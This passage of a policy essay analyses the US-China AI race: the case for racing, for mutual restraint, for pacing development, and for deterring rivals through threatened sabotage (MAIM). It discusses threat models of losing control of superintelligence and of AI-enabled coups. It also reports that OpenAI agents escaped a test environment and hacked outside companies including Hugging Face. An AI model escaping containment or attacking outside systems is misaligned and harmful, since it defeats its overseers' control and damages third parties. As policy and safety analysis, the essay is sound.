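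Schriver and Kuiken had become chair and vice chair by the time the commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report's AI proposals include security reviews for some uses of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would also have to show that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Radio Free Asia's summary doesn't mention an AGI programme.

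### What Washington means by winning

The Trump administration also talks about a race, but usually means something broader than superintelligence. It called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and set "global dominance" in AI as the goal. It reasoned that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan therefore called for fewer regulations, more data centres, and exports of American chips and models to allies. A country could win this race by selling more AI than its rivals, without building a system that could overpower them.

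American intelligence agencies took a similar view in their annual threat assessment of March 2026. They treated AI as a component of national power and China as the main competitor, according to Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) highlights AI's use in combat and its effect on economic competitiveness.

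Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development. In late September 2026 he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Congress may push harder than Trump to keep chips from China. Democrats won both houses in November, and members of both parties want stricter export controls after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither party needs to believe in superintelligence to support such controls, because the same chips are also useful for ordinary AI.

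### What Beijing means by winning

The Chinese government set its best-known AI goal in 2017, when the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) notes that practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI mentions this goal. The State Council's "AI Plus" document of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

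China's leaders have sometimes used language closer to that of the American debate. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's group of senior officials, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications. According to Buckley and Barnes in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, he told the Politburo in January 2026 to "adopt extraordinary measures" in the drive for core technologies.

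The Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, is running a campaign to obtain advanced chips, according to foreign officials who spoke anonymously to Buckley and Barnes. They say a team that answers directly to the minister collects intelligence on the chip industry and helps Chinese companies smuggle chips. The minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a Party journal in April that his agency should "deepen the struggle against blockades" and advance AI innovation and its applications. China rejects the specific allegations of espionage against Nvidia.

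### Would declaring a race start one?

Opponents of racing worry that declaring a race will cause one. If Washington announces that it is seeking a decisive advantage, Beijing has a reason to start its own project, which American officials can then cite as proof that they were right. China's chip campaign gives this objection some support. Xi and Chen both present the campaign as a response to foreign restrictions, and Xi set up the Party commission coordinating it in 2023, soon after Washington began banning exports of Nvidia's advanced chips. But the 2030 goal is older than the bans, so the bans can't be the only cause of China's ambitions.

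Proponents often reply that China is already racing, but Aschenbrenner didn't go that far in 2024. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, which he expected as AI began to automate software engineering and earn enormous revenues. He thought American silence wouldn't keep China out of the race, because China would see American success anyway. In his view, the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort without waiting for proof of one.

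There is some evidence that China has begun the effort. Xi has asked for extraordinary measures, and Chinese spies are trying to get the chips that a large project would need. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has said his company is aiming for AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that China is releasing open-weight models as a strategy to make other countries depend on it.

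Most of this shows that China wants to catch up in AI and profit from it. Giving models away could make China rich and influential, but it would be an odd way to pursue sole control of superintelligence. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the commission itself, locates China's advantage in its factories, which generate data as they adopt AI and could keep doing so without the best chips. Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told Congress that China was a "fast-following adversary" whose ambitions exceeded its abilities. He named capital, talent and chips as its weak points. In August two senators introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require an official report on the subject.

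China is competing hard in AI, and some of its companies want to build superintelligence, but neither its published plans nor its leaders' reported speeches reveal a state project to get there first. Proponents often claim more than this public evidence supports. A secret project is possible, though a shortage of advanced chips would make it harder to run.

If China is mainly following the United States, racing faster may not widen America's lead. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a better American model also gives Chinese developers a better model to copy. Securing the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner advises, and taking measures against this kind of copying would both widen the lead without requiring the United States to go faster.

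## The case for mutual restraint by agreement

Better security at American laboratories would protect the country's lead, but it could also make war more likely. China has little need for force while it can keep up cheaply by stealing American research. If better security stops the theft, China may have to choose between attacking the American project and letting it succeed. Katzke and Futerman describe this dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they argue that the states able to build superintelligence should agree not to build it.

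Their argument starts from the other side's assumptions and reaches a different conclusion. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to protect themselves. From these assumptions they derive three dangers that a racing state would have to get past in turn: a rival could stop the project by force, the state could lose control of the system, and the people running the system could take over the country. A state with a hypothetical 80% chance of getting past each danger would get past all three only about half the time.

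### Attack by a rival

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could stop China and Russia from retaliating with nuclear weapons, both would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would then have a reason to destroy the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.

An attacker would have to hope that the war stayed limited. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and bet that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war over a data centre. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that this would be a safe bet, only that a government might prefer it to permanent insecurity. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were falling behind regularly went to war. (Players risk nothing by attacking, so this is weak evidence about governments.)

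They see three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of such a war, and they think it can't rely on any of them:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the state would have no reason to race against them.
- It might hide how close it was to success. But rivals can watch its construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and researchers, and they can bribe or blackmail the staff. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.
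- Its rivals might hold off because they thought they could still win. But they would only think so in a close race, where nobody has time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead so that the leader can stop for safety work, and a rival that far behind would have little hope of winning.

The list leaves out a rival that is unsure whether superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. A government that put the chance at one in ten might think that enough to justify its own project, but not enough to justify risking nuclear war. Such uncertainty may help explain why China hasn't attacked American data centres, although several American companies openly aim to build superintelligence. This uncertainty protects a project less as it gets closer to success, because the rival then has better evidence of what the system can do.

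Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race could also lead to accidental nuclear war. AI might help a country find its enemy's submarines and missiles, or the enemy might only fear that it could. Nuclear powers would then keep their weapons ready to fire at shorter notice and take more ambiguous warnings seriously. Faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to notice a mistake or call the other side.

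### Loss of control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat every other army could defeat its maker's army too. Loss of control would be more likely because the system would have to outmatch everyone else's best AI as well as their armies, which suggests that it would have to improve extremely fast. Methods that controlled one generation of AI might fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have little time to find new ones. A race would also draw people and money away from that work.

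Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why time matters. In the model, a developer is safe as long as its systems stay below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Tests can show that it is about to cross that line, but this helps little if competition prevents it from stopping. Racing also reduces what safety researchers can learn along the way. If it doubles the pace of AI progress, they have half as long to study and work with each generation of AI before it is replaced.

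Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced AI to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. This is a good reason not to stop while AI systems are too weak to teach researchers much, but it does little to justify rushing past systems that can. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed his mind on roughly these grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying AI to learn about its dangers was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

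### Takeover at home

The third danger is capture by a country's own leaders. A system that could overpower a nuclear-armed state could also overpower the police and the courts at home, so a country that raced to build one to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship could become a dictatorship itself.

This argument holds only if superintelligence would do the work of the people whose cooperation a takeover now requires. The American armed forces could already defeat any opponent at home. One reason they haven't taken over is that a general who wanted to would need thousands of people to go along with him. Advocates of racing can't easily deny that superintelligence would replace those people, since they expect it to do research, design weapons and fight with little human help.

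Katzke and Futerman argue that even a controlled superintelligence would have to answer to democratic institutions, and that nobody yet knows how to arrange this. A fast, secret project would leave no room for the work it requires in political philosophy, ethics and institutional design as well as engineering. They also suspect the problem may have no solution. If no institution could limit so much power, the best possible outcome would be an enlightened despot. In that case a slow, open project would also endanger democracy, and the argument would count against building superintelligence at all.

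### Would restraint prevent capture or postpone it?

As long as an agreement to hold back lasts, there is no superintelligence to capture. But the agreement doesn't change what a leader would gain from having one. A president who wanted machines to replace his supporters would still want them, so he would have reason to cheat in secret and to take personal charge of whatever research the agreement allowed.

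Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the danger of misuse remains even after a country has avoided it. A country might prevent capture for years and then face the threat again because the technology, the institutions or the people in charge had changed. On this view, a temporary agreement only postpones the problem.

Postponing superintelligence could still be very valuable. Legislatures need time to write and debate laws, and better AI can't speed this up much. In the invented case of Arvia, parliament never decided who could give the system instructions. Ten more years would have given it a chance to decide, and without a race against Belmar the president would have had a much weaker excuse for moving the work to a closed site. But if parliament hadn't used the time, the president would eventually have gained the same power, from a system that engineers had spent ten more years making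 reliable.

A treaty that covered only superintelligence would still leave governments free to replace soldiers and officials with less capable AI. A leader could use the years of restraint to reduce the number of people he depended on. Forethought's coup scenarios involve AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as hacking and strategy, and such AI may fall well short of superintelligence.

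### A broader case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion as Katzke and Futerman from a longer list of risks. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they name five:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power from humans.
- The people who control AI use it to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
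- AI causes one disruption after another until society can't recover.
- Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until humans have lost control even though each system does what its users want.

Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first of these. The other four also need political solutions, such as a treaty or rules about who may use the technology. The five risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who finds one far-fetched still has reason to worry about the rest. The same development can also lower one risk and raise another. If AI turns out to be easy to control, a takeover by AI becomes less likely, but misuse by its owners may become more likely.

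Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that AGI would give its first developer a decisive advantage. The leader might need to be far ahead, not just one step ahead, and rivals could close the gap by theft or stop the leader by sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how each part of their case changes a state's payoffs. A state that holds back alone gets 0 in every row of the payoff table.

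| | Both race | Racing alone | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, and the last is a trust dilemma. In the last row, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in three. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters.)

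The third row supports restraint less than they suggest. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. But it still does better by racing if its rival races, so racing never leaves it worse off than restraint would. Their conclusion therefore depends on the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would make AI safer and might make war less likely. Someone sceptical about cooperation could accept every earlier step and still want to race.

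A trust dilemma can also arise in another way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, but they subtract nothing for the harm that an uncontrolled system would do to the country racing alone. Any subtraction for that harm would take the payoff below 3, making mutual restraint the better outcome even without the extra benefits of cooperation.

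They don't say whether a state should race if it is certain its rival will. They think no state can be certain of this, and that racing makes a state's rivals more likely to race.

### What if a state wants to dominate?

Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival and seek power mainly to protect themselves, a view called defensive realism. Some governments may want dominance for its own sake, and a government that valued it highly enough would accept the dangers of a race.

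The best reply in *The Manhattan Trap* is that people who favour racing make this assumption themselves. They say that the United States must build superintelligence to avoid domination by China, and they deny that they want an empire. They therefore can't reject restraint on the grounds that America would rather dominate.

He can still say that China would. The reply doesn't settle this, because it is about the motives of the country being urged to race. But the first two dangers would matter to an ambitious government too, since it would gain nothing from a race that ended in nuclear war or in a system that ignored its orders.

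A state that only wants to survive might also race, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, it will build, even though the 10% risk falls on everyone alive. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when considering whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

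An agreement could work without anyone being as selfless as Compton. In the example, the United States would be safer holding back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%. The example leaves out the risks of war and capture. If these risks raised the total risk of building to 15%, an agreement would only have to bring China's chance below 15%.

The argument is weaker against a leader who wants to rule alone, because he would welcome the third danger. He has to avoid only the other two, and with an 80% chance of avoiding each, he succeeds 64% of the time. If he values failure at 0 and mutual restraint at 3, he will race against a rival that is holding back if he values ruling alone at more than about 4.7. Restraint then depends on whether other people in his country can stop him.

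### Who asks for restraint, and on what terms

People use the word "pause" for several different proposals. A ban would forbid superintelligence with no plan to allow it later. A conditional halt would stop the work until developers had met certain conditions. A slower pace would let the work continue, with more time for safety at each stage.

The best-known public appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories call for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition wouldn't cover ordinary AI. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its director, Anthony Aguirre,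 acknowledged that many people want powerful tools for science and medicine.

The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

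The Statement's conditions offer only partial protection against capture. A system could be safe and controllable even if a single person controlled it. The Statement's introduction, reprinted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, mentions the loss of freedom and civil liberties. But public support is the only condition that might stop a would-be dictator, and the Statement doesn't specify how to measure it or who would do so.

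The Future of Life Institute also polled 2,000 American adults, and a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) gives some of the results. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it had been proven safe, and only 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development. The poll came from the organisation behind the campaign, and people can easily agree that a dangerous technology should be safe first. The figures don't measure how many Americans would still want to wait if China went ahead.

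AI company employees made a more cautious request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It came out with 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, all from companies building frontier AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

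News reports differed on what the signatories wanted. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call to slow down. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. OpenAI's endorsement fits Nolan's narrower reading. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to slow it. Mowshowitz argues for preparing early because, in his view, governments and companies won't be able to improvise an agreement once they need it.

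In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for a slowdown now. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

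- Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

None of this would halt the training of new models. In his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks the benefits are large, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want a pause that every relevant country joined. Such a pause would mostly remove the worry about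 authoritarian states, leaving only his other two reasons. Katzke and Futerman's argument is about this kind of pause.

A slower pace is also hard to define. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. Under their proposal, a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, and they warn against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

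The companies might also slow down in a way that makes capture easier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might prevent some misuse by outsiders, but it would also give company insiders exclusive access to the most capable systems, which Forethought considers one of the main routes to a coup.

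Outside evaluators could reduce that danger if they had real power. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to supervisors inside banks, because the threat of government penalties backs those supervisors. He also doubts that an industry can restrain itself against its financial interests, and notes that Amodei's concern hasn't led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators also haven't received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

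Neither government has accepted Amodei's plan. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and keep American dominance. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese reaction is understandable, because accepting these terms would mean agreeing to stay behind. By contrast, under the agreement that Katzke and Futerman propose, the United States would give up its own attempt to build superintelligence in return for China doing the same.

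## The case for deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects

An agreement to hold back works only if each government believes the other will keep it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think threats could replace that trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to use a danger that Katzke and Futerman also describe, an attack by a frightened rival, as a deterrent. A state has little reason to start building superintelligence if it knows that its rivals would wreck the project before it could finish.

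They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

### How the threat would work

A government would fear a rival's superintelligence project whether the rival kept control of the superintelligence or lost it. Promises of good behaviour wouldn't help much, because the winner would later be strong enough to break them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured if the United States said its own superintelligence was peaceful.

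Suppose Belmar's spies learn that Arvia is about to let AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion, and they consider it the most likely way for one state to leap ahead. Belmar tells Arvia to stop. If Arvia continues, Belmar interferes with the project in small ways at first, then more openly and destructively, with physical attack among the most severe options. Arvia can end this at any stage by giving up the recursion. If the threat works, Belmar never has to carry it out, and Belmar doesn't start a recursion either, because Arvia can make the same threat.

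Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten one another's AI projects, and they want to make the standoff safer. They say they aren't urging anyone to attack. They want governments to make the steps of escalation known in advance, build data centres away from cities, and leave ordinary AI services alone. They prefer deterrence to a moratorium, which they think states couldn't enforce, and to an American attempt to gain a monopoly before rivals can intervene, which they think would provoke sabotage.

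The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows how a threat can replace trust. In that game, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each state and a mutual race 1, while a state that raced alone got 4 and left its rival with 0. Now suppose each state has a probability $q$ of stopping a rival that races alone, and that a stopped bid leaves both with 2. (This is less than 3 because the sabotage does damage.) Racing alone is then worth $4(1 - q) + 2q = 4 - 2q$. Holding back while the other side races is worth $2q$. If $q$ is 0.8, the payoffs are:

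| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1.6, 2.4 |
| A races | 2.4, 1.6 | 1, 1 |

Each state now does better by holding back, no matter what the other does, and the same is true whenever $q$ is above 1/2. Arvia has to believe that each state could probably stop the other, but it doesn't have to think well of Belmar.

The threat could also deter a leader who wants sole control and doesn't care what a race would do to his country. In the earlier example, such a leader had an 80% chance of escaping attack and would race if he valued ruling alone at more than about 4.7. If deterrence cut that chance to 20%, he would race only if he valued it at more than about 19.

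### Can a rival see a bid, and where is the line?

Under MAIM, states threaten to strike first, whereas in the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say that objections about whether a victim could retaliate or identify its attacker are therefore irrelevant. But unlike Iran, the states most likely to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons.

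Striking first also requires better information than retaliating against a nuclear attack. A government can usually tell when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons, but a data centre may look the same from outside whether it is running a recursion or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, and that security at most AI companies is so lax that well-resourced states can find out what they are doing.

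That second advantage would disappear if the companies improved their security, as Aschenbrenner urges. MAIM's supporters don't want states to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. But they also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so a company would have to find a way to keep criminals out while still letting enemy spies see a reasonable amount of its work.

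A government that can't see a rival's project clearly may attack one that was never a threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this objection, and Jason Ross Arnold added that a sudden jump in capability could catch a rival unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that both problems come with any race to superintelligence. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if it had never heard of MAIM. But a doctrine of striking first makes a mistake more damaging, because it makes an attack the expected response to bad news. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

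Even with good information, governments would have to agree on what they were looking for. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI assists people. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, because companies are handing over the work gradually. A company whose ten remaining human researchers approve nearly everything its AI systems suggest could say that it hadn't crossed the line.

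David Abecassis worries that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest a recursion would take months or years. If those projections are wrong, states could draw the line earlier, but that would forbid more ordinary research and give companies more reason to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example supports MAIM less than it seems to, because everyone would notice if the grid failed and only the size of the response is uncertain, whereas the two sides might disagree about whether a recursion had happened at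 all. Rivals may also have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, and they expect continuing talks to make the line clearer.

### Would sabotage do more than cause delay?

Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so a state may as well race. In the game above, a stopped bid would then leave the racing state with 3, the same as mutual restraint. Racing alone would be worth $4 - q$, which is more than 3 unless sabotage is certain to succeed. For the threat to deter anyone, a failed bid has to leave a state worse off than if it had never tried. Nuclear retaliation easily meets this condition, since a state that loses its cities is far worse off than if it had not attacked.

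A state that tried and failed would at least have wasted its money, and escalating interference might damage much more than the forbidden project. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a state would take that risk. They add that the threats would be useful even against one that did, because it would have to spend heavily on protection and might switch to less dangerous methods to avoid the worst attacks. This claim is more modest than the original, because a determined rival would still be racing, though more slowly and perhaps more carefully.

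It is unclear whether states could cause a long delay. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chain for the best AI hardware for months or years, but this would do less to slow a project that already had its chips. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came might also be able to prevent it.

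Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support deterrence as one alternative to racing, but they think it would slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly agree, and hope to delay superintelligence for some years while states set up inspections and other checks. Under the standoff described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a recursion could still happen eventually, but Hendrycks and colleagues want any attempt to take place under close supervision, after long preparation and without pressure from competitors.

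### Would the threats start a war?

A threat that risks war may be too frightening to carry out. Suppose this risk makes a stopped bid worth −1 to each side instead of 2. Arvia would want to avoid that, but once it has started, Belmar gets 0 by giving in and −1 by stopping it. Belmar should therefore give in, and if Arvia expects that, it has no reason to hold back. The threat becomes believable again if Belmar thinks living under Arvia's superintelligence would be worth −10 rather than 0, as in the case for racing. MAIM therefore works best between governments that fear coming second as much as Aschenbrenner does.

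It is doubtful that China is alarmed enough about superintelligence to act as MAIM predicts. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks MAIM into a chain of premises. It assigns a probability of about 70% to the first, which depends on China becoming more aware of what AI could do, and cautions that Chinese officials may still find talk of a decisive advantage too speculative. It also expects that dozens of nuclear warheads could survive even an attack aided by very advanced AI, which gives a nuclear state less reason to panic. Mazarr reads most reports on Chinese thinking as describing a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

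Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. Those preparations would probably give a government the option of sabotage, but a president would need much more persuading to use it against a nuclear power.

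A LessWrong essay, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely. The first claim doesn't hold in general, because the game above does have an equilibrium. But the equilibrium depends on $q$, which no government can measure in advance. If Arvia puts Belmar's chance of stopping it at 30% and Belmar puts that chance at 80%, Arvia will race and Belmar will attack.

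Better defences around AI projects could raise the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems.

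The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage in response would be self-defence. They expect governments to come to accept this view, as they did mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, most of the world would see a state that attacked a foreign company's data centre as the aggressor.

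Governments might also have to decide in a hurry. In exercises run by RAND, participants advised the American government after someone had developed AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise can't show what a real president would do, but the result suggests that this belief, which MAIM relies on to make threats credible, would also leave less time to check the facts.

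### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's military uses of AI. They present the strategy as a way to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than as a way to win the race or slow it down.

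The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, such as the missile submarine. Enough submarines would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, which made such an attack pointless. An AI industry that could withstand an attack would likewise give a rival less to gain from attacking, and Americans less reason to panic about a rival's progress.

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, has a similar aim. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for accidents and misuse. He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when one side could disarm the other. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes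 further and argues that a resilient country might fall behind early and still pull ahead later.

MAIM depends on data centres staying visible and vulnerable, while Rideout calls for them to be able to survive an attack. If China relied on MAIM and the United States adopted Rideout, China would see itself losing the ability to stop an American bid. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. The promises and reassurances Mazarr proposes are meant to prevent that interpretation, but a government that distrusted American promises about superintelligence would probably distrust these too.

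Rideout makes most sense if countries can counter a rival's AI as it improves. If a leader could pull decisively ahead within weeks, protecting data centres wouldn't keep other countries safe. Rideout also wouldn't by itself give safety researchers more time, because it doesn't slow AI development.

### A leader with no ambitions abroad

Deterrence depends on foreign governments feeling threatened. A leader who wanted to use AI only to rule his own country for life might not threaten them. He could automate his army and civil service without attempting a recursion, just as he could under a treaty that covered only superintelligence. Other states might dislike this, but they would have little reason to risk a war over it, and some of them might be doing the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses how to distribute power over AI, but it doesn't include capture by a country's own leader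 among the three dangers it sets out, which are disruptive power in the hands of rival states, misuse by terrorists, and loss of control.

The standoff might even help such a leader. The danger of sabotage would give Arvia's president another reason to move the project to a closed site and decide who may enter. He and a few advisers would probably also make the decisions about threatening Belmar's project. Belmar's spies might then know more about Arvia's systems than Arvia's parliament did. Inspections could correct this if the results went to legislators as well as to Belmar, but Belmar would need to know only whether Arvia was attempting a recursion, not who gave the systems their orders.

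Deterrence would still limit a leader who had removed every check at home. If he then tried to build superintelligence, foreign threats might be the only thing left to stop him. Some people would rather turn those threats into shared authority over the technology, and *agi governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes doing so by combining MAIM with earlier plans for international control.

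## The case for joint development and shared gains, and the power it would create

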